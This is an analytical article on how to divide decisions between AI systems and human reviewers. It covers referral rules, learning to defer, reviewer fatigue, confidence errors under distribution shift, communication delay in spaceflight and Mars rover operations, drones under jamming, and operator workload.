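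*Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) reports the opposite result from a small medical pilot. Every participant became more accurate with guidance from the language model that had referred the case, and the guidance helped even when the model was wrong. Guidance may work better than a bare label because it gives people something to check. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their result will hold for other tasks or for experts. It is probably safer to tell a radar operator with 12 seconds per contact that the software was unsure, without showing its label.

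The wildlife study also casts doubt on the referral index's assumption that the human's errors are independent of the AI's. Without seeing the AI's prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the images that the AI classified correctly but only 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than chance. If the same images are hard for both, a human's average accuracy overstates how much they will help with referred cases. In the radar study, error rates in the second experiment were similar to those in the first, but the human's better decision tree may explain that.

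Referral can save a lot of work. Bondi and colleagues chose a rule that referred about 1% of images, and estimated that it would cut a month's human review from 302 hours to about three.

### Confidence thresholds and learning to defer

The most common alternative to the referral index is a confidence threshold. The AI keeps a case if it assigns its top answer a probability at or above a chosen level, and refers the rest. *GLiDE* (2026), which describes a fast decision model, gives the two standard measures for such a rule. Coverage is the share of cases the AI keeps, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. If the AI keeps 20 of 30 contacts and mislabels two, coverage is 67% and selective risk is 10%. A higher threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers the risk.

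A threshold is easy to set up because it needs no data about the human. But it treats the contacts at p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 alike, because the AI's confidence is the same for both, and it doesn't account for whether the reviewer is any better than the AI.

A variant called conformal prediction uses a set of possible labels instead of a single score. The software builds the set so that it contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This guarantee holds on average across cases, and only if new cases resemble those used to calibrate the method. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes that the AI keep a case only if the set has exactly one label. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) adds the cost of review and the human's error rate, and derives break-even points for referral similar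 to those in the radar example.

Learning to defer trains the referral rule on past cases that include both the correct answer and the human's answer. Training counts an error whenever the AI keeps a case and gets it wrong, or refers a case that the human gets wrong. It adjusts both the AI's predictions and the referral rule to reduce the total. According to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), the ideal rule refers a case when the human is at least as likely to be right as the AI's best answer.

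Mou and colleagues trace referral to Chow's 1957 work on classifiers that may decline to answer. In 2018, Madras and colleagues extended the idea to include what happens after the AI declines. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag found a training method for such systems that, with enough data, leads to the ideal rule.

The referral index compares human and AI in much the same way, but it weights the two kinds of error differently and allows for task load. Learning to defer instead trains a rule that can pick out the cases that suit a particular person. In Kaza's model, an operator's error rates are the same for every contact of the same true type, while a trained rule could account for an operator who is good with slow aircraft but often misreads electronic emissions. Training such a rule takes a lot of data. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that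 most methods learn the rule in advance for one model and one human, so a new operator or a software update could make it out of date.

A learned referral rule does not always improve on a simple confidence threshold. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) compared the two on 1,218 prompts in a preregistered analysis and detected no difference at any of four referral rates. The margins of error allowed for a gain or loss of at most half a percentage point. The reviewer was another AI model, and it was right where the first was wrong on only about 3% of prompts, so the rule had few such cases to learn from. A human reviewer might provide more of them.

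The same test shows that referring more prompts can lower the combined score. The first model scored 92.7% alone, and the reviewer scored 87.5%. Referring the least certain 10% of prompts raised the combined score to 93.4%, but referring half of them lowered it to 87.7%.

### Tired reviewers and long queues

Kaza and colleagues let people rest between rounds, so their error rates reflect how much an operator has to do in two minutes but not how long the operator has been working. Longer shifts also affect accuracy. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning.

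Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained a referral rule for a human whose accuracy depends on the number of cases referred so far. In one of their examples, accuracy starts at 80%, climbs to 95% as the person warms up and then falls towards 50%. Because referrals eventually lower the person's accuracy on later cases, it can make sense for the AI to decide a moderately hard case itself and save the human for a harder one. On four sets of images, the rule was more accurate than earlier methods that referred the same share of cases. However, the human was simulated and never recovered from fatigue within a session.

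Mou and colleagues instead gave the software a running record of whether the person's recent answers were right. In simulations based on the accuracy curves of three people who had labelled images, the new referral rule raised combined accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points over ordinary learning to defer. Gains were similar when the researchers replayed the three people's actual answers, although the smallest could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from learning when people usually become less accurate. Removing the running record lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, but the record helped more when a person departed from the usual pattern.

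Kaza's algorithm also needs to see a whole batch before it ranks the cases. On many missions cases arrive one at a time, and the software has to decide about each without knowing what will come next. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out the best rule for this situation when referred cases join a queue. The AI should refer a case if:

cost of an error × chance that the AI is wrong > cost of one more referral

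The right-hand side includes the expert's time and the extra delay for every case behind this one in the queue, so it grows with the backlog. Suppose an error loses 12 points. If no other cases are waiting and a referral loses 1 point, the AI should refer any case it has less than a 92% chance of getting right. If the queue is long and a referral loses 6 points, that threshold drops to 50%. The AI then decides more of the hard cases during a surge, when mistakes may also matter most, so someone should approve that behaviour before the mission. Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right, but tired reviewers make mistakes, so a real queue would justify even fewer referrals.

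### Confident mistakes

All these rules depend on the AI's estimate of its own reliability. Suppose a hostile aircraft imitates an airliner so well that the AI assigns it p = 0.01. The AI's expected cost is 0.12 points and the human's is 0.38, so the index is negative and the AI decides the case itself. The actual cost is 12 points. A better ranking of the cases would not help, because the contact looks like one of the safest in the batch.

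Smaller errors in p also lead to worse referral decisions. A system is well calibrated if, for example, 2% of the contacts it rates at p = 0.02 turn out to be hostile. If 10% of them are hostile, the AI's expected loss on each is 1.2 points instead of the 0.24 it calculates. The human's is 0.49, so the software keeps contacts it should refer.

Conditions unlike the training data make such errors more likely. Lehmann and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which shares only its main title with the study of AI advisers described earlier. They added artificial cloud, blur and noise to satellite and aerial images and tested 16 image models on them. With clean images, setting aside the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence improved accuracy on the rest. This benefit disappeared as the images got worse, and for some models setting those cases aside lowered accuracy on the rest.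 Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but confidence stayed so high that the models would have kept nearly every case.

The usual corrections did not solve the problem. Rescaling the confidence scores on clean images made no useful difference under cloud, and averaging several models helped only partly. A third method roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. The researchers damaged the images artificially and trained only a small final layer on top of each model, so fully retrained models might do better. But a drone that loses its view to smoke or cloud could have the same problem, and its operator might receive fewer referrals when more were needed.

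A safeguard therefore needs a signal other than confidence. Lehmann and colleagues suggest looking inside the model for signs that an input differs from the training data, though they did not test whether this would improve referral. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) includes a fallback, an action chosen in advance for cases the software detects as unlike its training data. For a rover, that might mean stopping and sending a picture. Annett and Giordano's stakes-based checkpoints also avoid relying on confidence.

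Random checks are another safeguard against a fault that affects hundreds of cases. In the radar experiment, a confidently mislabelled contact had a 7 in 30 chance of reaching the human under the blind policy and almost no chance under the informed policy. A designer could fill most of the operator's places by index and leave one or two for contacts chosen at random. If the software's p is right, reviewing a contact at p = 0.02 loses only 0.15 points on average, plus whatever the operator could have saved by reviewing another contact instead.

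Without such checks, the software's errors may go undetected because, as Saketos and colleagues note, a system gets no feedback on the answers it accepts. If it overestimates its accuracy early on, it stops referring those cases and so loses the data that would correct the estimate. Their algorithm starts with a pessimistic estimate and refers cases until expert answers justify a higher one. Mou and colleagues describe the reverse problem, in which a system that has stopped referring cases to a tired expert can't detect when the expert recovers.

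### Who sets the penalties

The experimenters chose the penalties of 12 and 8 points, and participants did not know them. On a real mission, the penalties would determine which decisions a human sees. Suppose a false alarm carries a penalty of 120 points instead of 8, because it could mean firing on an airliner. With the same human error rates, the range of p worth referring shifts from 0.03–0.83 to 0.35–0.99. The AI now refers the contact at p = 0.9, which it previously labeled hostile by itself, and decides the one at p = 0.1 without the human.

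Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that responsible authorities must decide in advance how to weigh the risk of letting an attacker through against the risk of killing civilians. His example is a threat report that mentions only a white van, which leaves soldiers who later see one to make that trade-off themselves. Santoro thinks that people under fire can't make it consistently, and that it should be settled through doctrine, rules of engagement, and legal and political accountability. He argues that operators should watch for signs that the whole system is failing instead of overriding individual decisions.

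One objection is that combat is too varied for rules made in advance. Santoro replies that if a situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, a single stressed operator "with no more information than the system itself possesses" is unlikely to do better. Referral is useful mainly when the human has better information than the system, so it is compatible with his main point. The authorities can set the penalties beforehand, and the human can still decide the cases where review should reduce the expected cost.

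The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 doesn't rule out this arrangement. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but, as Santoro notes, doesn't specify at what point. Setting the penalties is itself an exercise of judgement, and probably a more important one than any single approval, because it affects every case.

Any fixed rule implicitly puts a number on a civilian death, though officials may be reluctant to state one. If software may call a contact hostile only when p is at least 0.9, and no human review is available, the rule treats a false alarm as nine times as bad as a miss. An engineer who picks 0.9 because it sounds cautious has set that ratio for the commander. It would be better for the commander to choose the ratio and sign it, so that investigators can later tell a bad policy from a software fault.

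A single pair of penalties won't suit every situation, because missing a missile aimed at a crowded ship is much worse than missing a scout drone. Commanders could approve several sets in advance, for example one for peacetime patrols and one for an attack in progress. During the mission, someone would still have to make the key decision of which set applies, and in 2003 the Patriot batteries were in effect using the wrong one.

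## Dependence on the communications link

Referring a case to a human helps only if the case reaches them and their answer gets back in time. Both depend on a communications link, which can be limited by its delay (the time a signal takes to arrive), capacity (the amount of data it can carry per second) or availability (the share of the time it works).

Signal delay adds the same round-trip time to every decision. A reviewer can still finish as many independent cases in a day, because they can judge one while others are in transit. Delay does much more harm when each decision depends on the result of the last. Suppose a signal takes 20 minutes each way and controllers need 15 minutes per step. A rover that waits for a new instruction after every step gets at most eight instructions in an eight-hour day, however many controllers are on duty.

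When the link has low capacity, the reviewer either waits longer for the evidence or decides with less of it. When the link is unavailable, no decision arrives and the vehicle takes its default action. Engineers know years ahead when the Sun will block the link to Mars, which has a long delay, whereas an enemy can jam a drone's radio without warning even though it has almost no delay. An AI adviser at the control centre removes none of these problems, because the human's decision still has to travel over the link to the vehicle.

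### What a reviewer can check over a slow link

*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) sent the Perseverance rover a map of about one square kilometre of Mars in December 2025. Each pixel covers 50 by 50 centimetres, so the map has about four million pixels. A vehicle sending an uncompressed image of that size to a human reviewer, at eight bits per pixel, would need about 53 minutes over a link that carries 10,000 bits per second.

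| What the vehicle sends | Size in bits | Time to send | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 32 million | 53 minutes | Anything visible at 50 cm per pixel |
| Whole area at 5 m per pixel | 320,000 | 32 seconds | Large features, but not boulders |
| One 100-metre square in full detail | 320,000 | 32 seconds | Obstacles inside the square only |
| AI summary of 500 characters | 4,000 | 0.4 seconds | Whether the summary fits what the reviewer already knows |

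Tenfold compression would cut the first time to about five minutes, though it might blur the smaller rocks.

Suppose the summary describes a clear route with no boulder wider than two metres. The reviewer can't tell whether the software missed a boulder, mistook a hole for a shadow or photographed the wrong slope. An older satellite image might reveal a large mistake, but otherwise the reviewer has no grounds for refusing. The reviewer's approval therefore adds almost nothing to the software's judgement.

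The two middle rows together take about a minute and give the reviewer much more information. However, if the software picks the square, the square may leave out a hazard that the software never noticed, so a second, randomly chosen square is worth sending, like the random checks on referrals.

Choosing what to send is therefore part of the decision architecture. The *Endurance Science Workshop 2023 Final Report* (2025), on a proposed Moon rover, includes summarising and prioritising data for transmission in onboard science autonomy, alongside making decisions in real time. A hybrid design can send summaries of the cases the AI decides itself and full images of those it refers to human reviewers. Sending twenty full images a day would occupy the example link for almost 18 hours, while sending two images would take less than two hours.

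### Mission control

NASA runs the International Space Station in a way close to centralised review. *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations*, by Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, describes a front room of 15 to 20 system experts who monitor data, command the vehicle and oversee the crew's work. Other experts support them from back rooms, and during the day the network includes more than 80 people. An earlier analysis, *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* by Parisi, Panontin and colleagues (2023), puts the number at 85 or more, with about 660 years of combined experience at their consoles.

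That is almost eight years each. Four astronauts with the same average would have 31 years between them and have to cover every system on the vehicle. No crew can match the expertise of such a team, which is the best argument for making decisions on the ground. Controllers also have data and historical records that the crew lacks.

This expertise is most valuable for faults that nobody expected. Between 2001 and 2019 the station had 68 high-priority incidents, and 33 of them, about 1.7 a year, needed urgent diagnosis. At that rate, a three-year Mars mission would have about five urgent incidents, though a Mars ship would be a different and probably smaller vehicle. A crew can't rehearse every such fault, but a large ground team is likely to include someone who knows the failed part.

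Controllers also catch small mistakes as they happen. After the explosion on Apollo 13, controllers read out steps from several procedures, some with parts to leave out. A crew member repeated them back in three portions, and controllers confirmed each one. Those three confirmations add nine seconds of waiting when the round-trip delay is three seconds, 42 seconds when it is 14 seconds, and more than two hours when it is 44 minutes. A Mars crew would repeat the whole list in one message, but any correction from controllers would still arrive 44 minutes later.

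### The Moon, Mars and advice an hour old

The three-second figure is the approximate round-trip delay for the Apollo missions. NASA expects 4 to 14 seconds for Artemis, its current lunar programme. Relays and data processing presumably account for the increase, since the distance to the Moon is the same. On a Mars mission the delay can reach 22 minutes each way, and the Sun can block all communication for nearly two weeks.

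Parisi and colleagues estimate that advice to a Mars crew will be up to an hour out of date. They allow about 20 minutes for the crew's message to reach Earth, 15 for the specialists to work on the problem and 20 for the reply. The 15 minutes are an assumption, and a hard fault could take much longer.

To see what this would mean in practice, they imagined a real cooling loop failure from the space station happening on the way to Mars. The crew would face more than 30 alarms in the first half hour. They would have to start the pump recovery procedure at once and switch off equipment before it overheated, so the first advice from Earth would arrive after they had made the most urgent choices. The ground could still help find the cause and plan a spacewalk to replace the pump.

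The same analysis suggests which tasks pass from the ground to the crew as the round-trip delay grows.

| Round-trip delay | What the crew has to do without real-time help |
|---|---|
| About 3 seconds | Pilot the vehicle |
| 5 to 10 seconds | Carry out complex tasks, such as assembly on a spacewalk |
| 1 to 5 minutes | Make time-critical decisions, such as restarting a vital system |
| About 10 minutes | Manage the state of the vehicle, including urgent faults of unknown cause |

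The thresholds are notional, and few experiments have tested them. Parisi, McTigue and colleagues found 22 papers with suitable experiments on crews or teams working with a delayed partner, which gave 32 separate results. Of these, 28 came from delays typical of Mars, three from delays of under two seconds, and one from a delay in the range expected for the Moon. The lunar-range result came from an air traffic study in which controllers rated a five-second voice delay as less acceptable than a one-second delay. Because the study recorded opinions about a different job, it is weak evidence of how well astronauts would perform.

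Four papers tested problem-solving under Mars-like delays, but all used a delay of five minutes each way rather than the maximum of 22. With a five-minute delay, a crew can still get an answer within a quarter of an hour if ground control works fast, so these results may not apply to a crew that waits an hour.

The research the review cites suggests that shared understanding, coordination, performance and cohesion between crew and ground decline when communication is delayed. In a 2023 MIT thesis, *Investigating the Impact of Communication Delay on Mission Control*, Grace examined earlier simulated missions and space station data to see how this happens. With delayed communication, Mission Control had trouble understanding what the crew needed and keeping track of the situation, so it struggled to give consistent and accurate support. Crews then relied on it less.

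The size of the effect is uncertain. Parisi, Panontin and colleagues list small samples, weak controls and inconsistent measures among the problems with this research. They also cite a 2016 warning that low-fidelity simulations may underestimate the harm, especially for complex or dangerous tasks. Volunteers in a mock habitat know they can leave if something goes wrong.

### Can an onboard AI replace mission control?

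If the specialists are too far away, an AI aboard the spacecraft might supply some of their knowledge. A group at the University of California, Davis, is building such a system for spacewalks, with separate software agents for planning, monitoring and other mission control roles. Its paper, *AI-Enabled Decision Support for EVA Operations*, reports tests of general-purpose AI models on more than 600 spacewalk tasks. The models did well at retrieving procedures but much worse at planning several steps ahead and handling contingencies.

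Those weaknesses are in the areas where a crew most needs help from the ground. A crew could search its own manuals, perhaps more slowly, but 33 urgent faults of unknown origin would have required the kind of reasoning on which the models did badly. Newer models may do better, and the onboard system's simulations of the astronaut's body and the vehicle should catch some infeasible plans.

In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, Anderson (2026) surveyed astronauts and analog astronauts, who live in simulated missions on Earth. From a population of 123, 25 people completed the survey in June and July 2025. None favoured letting AI make decisions fully autonomously. They preferred an AI assistant under human supervision and considered an always-available override essential. They accepted more risk from AI in scientific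 experiments than in life support or navigation.

The survey is too small to show that nobody in the group disagrees. Even if 12 of the 123 favoured full autonomy, a random sample of 25 would miss all of them about one time in 18. The respondents also volunteered and answered questions about imagined scenarios, so their answers are evidence of what crews would accept, not of which design is safer. Their preference is still compatible with a long delay, because an astronaut can override an onboard AI without a link to Earth.

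### Mars rovers: planning on the ground

A rover has no crew aboard to make decisions, so its designers can leave a decision to people on Earth, give those people AI assistance, or let the rover's software decide. Mars missions have tried all three.

For 28 years, human planners have set the routes of Mars rovers. They study images and slopes and mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover takes up its next instructions. They normally send one set of commands per sol, or Martian day. In *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument*, Francis, Estlin and colleagues (2024) attribute this schedule to the signal delay and to Mars's rotation, since Earth has to be in the rover's sky. The signal takes at most 22 minutes, but the rover waits about a day for the next human decision, so a faster signal would help little if the schedule stayed the same.

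On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres respectively along routes planned by Anthropic's generative AI model Claude. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how the model analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables.

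JPL's announcement describes the route as made without input from human route planners. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes, so the drives were AI-assisted decisions. The drivers improved the plan at one narrow corridor by dividing the route more finely, because images from the rover's own cameras, which Claude hadn't seen, showed the sand ripples there more clearly.

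Two successful drives can't show that AI plans are as safe as human ones, and neither account compares the AI's routes with human plans for the same ground. Engineers expect the method to halve planning time, but that estimate comes from the company that makes the model. Even with faster planning, commands still wait for the next daily transmission, so the rover moves sooner only if human planners would have missed that transmission. The main benefit is probably less work for the planners.

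### Mars rovers: deciding on board

Perseverance can steer itself between waypoints. Its navigation software scans up to 15 metres ahead, compares possible paths and checks each wheel against the height of the ground, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025). Human operators mark areas it must stay within or avoid. On 19 June 2025 the rover drove 411.7 metres, a record for one sol, and chose its own path for 403 of them.

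If people on Earth had to approve each 15-metre stretch, the drive would have needed about 27 approvals. With one transmission per sol, these would take almost a month. Even if the link were open all day and people decided instantly, 27 round trips of 40 minutes would take 18 hours. The rover can cover the same distance in less than four and a half hours at the average speed for self-steered driving, about 93 metres per hour.

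IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover had completed about 90% of its travels autonomously by its 1,312th sol, compared with about 6.2% for Curiosity, which landed in 2012. Maimone and colleagues also give "over 90%", but their breakdown of all driving up to sol 1710 shows that the rover drove 75% of the distance in the mode that lets it avoid obstacles by itself. For another 23%, it followed the path from Earth without acting on its own view of the terrain, so the 75% figure is a better measure of how often the rover chose its route.

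People also set limits on the software. For about two months in 2024, Perseverance could not use autonomous navigation because the slopes exceeded a 16-degree limit or the rocks were too close together. Engineers had based the slope limit on the worst performance of a test rover in sand. They later revised this and other settings, and the rover then climbed slopes of more than 20 degrees with autonomous navigation.

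Engineers on Earth still handle serious problems. In 2005 the Opportunity rover sank into a sand ripple, and engineers needed 39 sols to analyse the problem and drive the rover out. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026) uses this case to argue that software can handle most normal driving but still cannot recover from unusual situations. This division of work is much like that in the hybrid radar-screen design, except that referring a problem to Earth takes at least a day.

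The referral rule should account for that lost day. Suppose the rover loses one sol by asking Earth and 39 by getting stuck, and Earth always finds a safe route. The rover should then ask whenever its chance of getting stuck on the next stretch is above 1 in 39, or about 2.6%. If getting stuck would end a mission with 1,000 sols of work left, the threshold falls to 0.1%. The second case is plausible, since the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never left it.

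Better onboard information can remove the need to ask Earth for directions. On long drives, Perseverance's estimate of its position used to be wrong by more than 35 metres in some cases. Space Daily reports that the rover would halt early when it might be too close to dangerous ground. Directions from Earth could take a sol or longer. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) describes a function that compares the rover's own panorama with an orbital map. The process takes about two minutes and is accurate to about 25 centimetres, according to *NASA's Perseverance rover now has its own 'GPS' on Mars*.

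The function runs on a commercial processor with faulty memory, so engineers had to replace the human check with a different check. The rover repeats the calculation and accepts a position only if two results agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. In the first full run, on 2 February 2026, one attempt failed and the next two matched. Repeating the calculation protects against random memory errors but not against a wrong map, which would give the same wrong answer twice.

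### What the 93% figure for AEGIS measures

AEGIS is software that chooses rocks for a rover's laser instrument, which vaporises a tiny spot and measures its chemical composition. Scientists normally choose targets from images taken after the rover has parked, and their commands may arrive hours later. AEGIS finds rocks in a new image, ranks them by criteria the scientists have set, such as size and brightness, and selects the best.

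*AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017) reports that, over 2.5 kilometres of new terrain, AEGIS picked the most desired type of material for Curiosity more than 93% of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 24% without intelligent targeting. Previously, the rover had sometimes fired its laser at a fixed angle. In JPL's *Laser-targeting A.I. Yields More Mars Science* (2017), lead engineer Raymond Francis recalls that those shots hit soil half the time.

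*AI for Science in Space* (2026) notes that the 93% measures delivery of the requested material, not the accuracy of any discovery. It adds that a fair comparison with human experts, which this figure does not provide, would give them the same images and the same time. Blind targeting is still the right baseline for judging what AEGIS adds, because no human choice is available in those hours.

AEGIS now chooses many of the laser targets on Perseverance. During an 83-sol drive campaign in 2024, the laser instrument measured 112 targets, 56 chosen by AEGIS and 56 by humans. In 12 of the 48 command plans, AEGIS chose every target. A poor choice usually wastes one measurement, so choosing a target is a less critical decision than crossing soft sand, and AEGIS's record doesn't justify handing over riskier decisions.

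The scientists still set the preferences and decide whether a result deserves a second look. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes a related point about PIXL, an instrument on Perseverance that measures for longer wherever its software detects something interesting. These longer measurements don't test the points that the software passed over. A strange rock that matches none of the scientists' criteria could go unnoticed in the same way.

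The table compares the three arrangements on Mars.

| | Humans on the ground | Humans on the ground with AI | Onboard software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Waypoints set by planners | The two drives of December 2025 | Obstacle avoidance; AEGIS |
| Who decides | Planners | Planners, who review the AI's route | Software, within human limits |
| Wait for a decision after something new appears | About a sol | About a sol | Seconds to minutes |
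| Main evidence | 28 years of missions | 456 metres of driving | About 32 km of self-steered driving; 170 AEGIS targets on Perseverance by September 2024 |
| Main weakness | Unusable for anything that can't wait | The same | Weak in unusual situations |

### Drones under jamming

The Sun blocks the link to Mars on a known schedule, but a jammer near a drone's target cuts the drone's link as it approaches, when the operator's decision matters most. A jammer is a transmitter that drowns out a radio signal with noise. Received radio power falls with the square of the distance from the transmitter, so the noise gets stronger as the drone flies towards the jammer, while the operator's signal gets weaker. Suppose the operator is 10 kilometres from the target, a jammer of equal power is beside the target, and the terrain affects both signals equally. Halfway there, the drone receives both at the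 same strength. At one kilometre from the target, the jammer's signal is 81 times as strong as the operator's, and at 500 metres it is 361 times as strong.

A drone that needs its operator to steer it all the way to the target will therefore often lose the link during the final approach. With terminal guidance, the operator picks the target on the video while the link still works, and onboard software then follows that object in the camera image and steers towards it. A human still makes the key decision, which is the choice of target.

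When the link fails, the operator loses the chance to cancel the attack. At 20 metres per second, the drone takes 25 seconds to cover the last 500 metres, long enough for a bus to pull up beside the target. Without a link, the operator can't turn the drone away, even if the bus is visible in the last frame of the video. If the software instead searches for a target of its own after losing the link, the AI makes the key decision. A brochure could describe either system as "autonomous", so a buyer should ask whether the human chose the particular object or only the area.

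Claims about hit rates under jamming are easy to misread. Suppose crews launch 100 manually piloted drones, 80 reach the area, jamming cuts the link to 60 of them, and half of the remaining 20 hit, for a total of 10 hits. With terminal guidance, 80 again reach the area, the software locks on to a target in 60 cases, and 42 of those hit. A seller could compare 70% hits per lock for the guided drones with 10% hits per launch for the manual ones. Counting both per launch gives 42% and 10%, which is still a large gain.

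A useful trial would compare drones with and without the guidance, using the same crews, targets and jamming, and would count every launch. It would also record which object each drone hit, because hitting the wrong vehicle is worse than missing. The trial would need to include smoke and camouflage, because a drone as overconfident as the image models in Lehmann's cloud tests could stay locked on the wrong object with nobody able to correct it.

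### Choosing the default action

The designs differ in how many decisions they leave to the default action when the link fails.

| Design | Key decisions that fall to the default action |
|---|---|
| Centralised review | All of them |
| AI-assisted, human at the control centre | All of them |
| AI-assisted, human aboard | None, though the crew loses outside advice |
| Hybrid, AI aboard and human at the control centre | Only the cases that the AI would have referred |

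The hybrid design has the fewest such cases of the three designs that rely on a distant human, but they are the ones its AI was least fit to decide. Letting the AI decide them when the link fails would remove human review from the cases the designers thought needed it.

Stopping is often the best default for a rover. Perseverance stayed parked for about a month around the end of 2025 while Mars was behind the Sun, as IFLScience's *Perseverance Has Completed a Marathon on Mars* reports, and it could drive on afterwards. Operations can also stop for reasons unrelated to the radio link. In January 2025, nearby wildfires closed JPL, and the team suspended rover operations for 12 days. AEGIS has a similar default. If it finds no suitable rock, the laser doesn't fire and the mission loses only one measurement.

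Some vehicles can't stop and wait. Real-time control from Earth was impossible when the OSIRIS-REx spacecraft descended to collect material from the asteroid Bennu, and *Space AI* (2025) describes how the spacecraft relied on autonomous guidance and hazard-aware navigation. Other vehicles can wait safely only for a while. A drone with 20 minutes of battery left that is 12 minutes from home can circle for at most eight minutes before it has to turn back. Its default action should therefore change with time, and its operators should know when it will change.

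Approval by exception also depends on the link, because a veto has to travel over it. If the system allows ten minutes for a veto and the round trip to Mars takes 40, any veto will arrive too late. The control centre can send a short signal every few seconds so that the vehicle can tell whether the supervisor is silent or the link has failed. The vehicle treats silence as permission only while those signals keep arriving, and otherwise waits for consent.

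An enemy can also exploit a drone's default response to losing the link. If the drone flies home, the enemy can protect the target by jamming the link instead of shooting the drone down, but if it attacks, jamming removes the operator's chance to prevent a mistake. A commander may reasonably accept the first weakness to avoid the second, or fit terminal guidance that is limited to targets the operator has already chosen.

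Operators can also adjust a default once they know more about the situation. In late 2024, Perseverance crossed ground so featureless that its cameras often couldn't measure how far it had moved. On two drives it treated this as a fault and stopped. For the third, planners switched off that response and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. The ground was firm, and the rover is designed to be able to free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward.

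## Operator workload and the number of vehicles one person can oversee

Even a perfect communication link is useful only if the operator is free to respond. An operator responsible for twenty drones may be busy with one when another needs help. When the drones fly for hours without trouble, the operator may also miss a rare but important warning. Still, companies and armies want each person to oversee many vehicles. A robotaxi company that needed one remote worker for every car would save little by removing the driver.

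### How to measure workload

With the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), operators rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Each scale runs from 0 to 100 in steps of five. In the original version, operators also compare the scales in all 15 possible pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. Each scale's weight is the number of times they choose it.

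Suppose a drone operator rates mental demand at 70, physical demand at 10, time pressure at 80, performance at 40 (a high number means a poor result), effort at 65 and frustration at 35. The plain average is 50. The operator then compares the scales in pairs, choosing the one that contributed more to the workload. If they choose time pressure five times, mental demand four, effort three, performance two and frustration once, the weighted score is 66. Many researchers skip the weights, so two studies of the same task can report different scores.

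Operators normally fill in the questionnaire afterwards, so their answers can hide a short peak in workload. Someone who had fifty quiet minutes and ten frantic ones may give a moderate rating, although the mistakes probably happened in those ten minutes. A secondary task can reveal the peak. The operator presses a button whenever a small light comes on, and slower presses suggest that the main task leaves little attention to spare. However, the extra task adds to the workload.

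Physiological signals such as heart rate, pupil size and brain activity can be recorded continuously without questioning the operator. However, pupils also widen in dim light, and heart rate also rises with fear or climbing stairs. A simpler measure is utilization, the share of time the operator spends on tasks. Software can log this, but it doesn't count time the operator spends thinking hard without touching anything.

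### Too much work and too little

In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight, with each person supervising 8, 12 or 16. Performance and situational awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance starts to fall seriously when operators are busy more than about 70% of the time.

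The limit is well below 100% partly because work queues up, and delays grow steeply as a reviewer's idle time approaches zero. Operators under a heavy task load also make more errors, as in the radar experiments, and have less time to check the software's output.

Long periods of idle watching cause a different problem, because people are poor at watching for rare events even when the task is easy. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand that occasionally jumped twice as far as usual. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. A supervisor whose vehicles need help once a week is in much the same position, and may also have forgotten how to deal with the fault.

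Giving an operator more vehicles can improve performance up to a point, because it keeps the person occupied. A system that alerts operators when they are needed also avoids much of the idle watching, provided the software can detect when it needs help.

### Routine gains and losses when automation fails

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, is the most cited evidence on this trade-off. More automation improved routine performance and, less clearly, reduced workload. But when the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse and knew less about what was happening. These losses were largest when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information.

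Roughly the same distinction separates centralised review with a good display from an AI-assisted decision. An operator who still has to choose an action keeps working through the situation, but can stop doing so when given a recommendation.

Whether the routine gains outweigh the losses depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose more automation cuts the error rate from 10% to 5% on routine cases but raises it from 30% to 70% on cases where the automation fails. Total errors fall as long as failures make up less than 11% of cases. If an error during a failure does 20 times as much harm as a routine one, the break-even point drops to about one case in 160.

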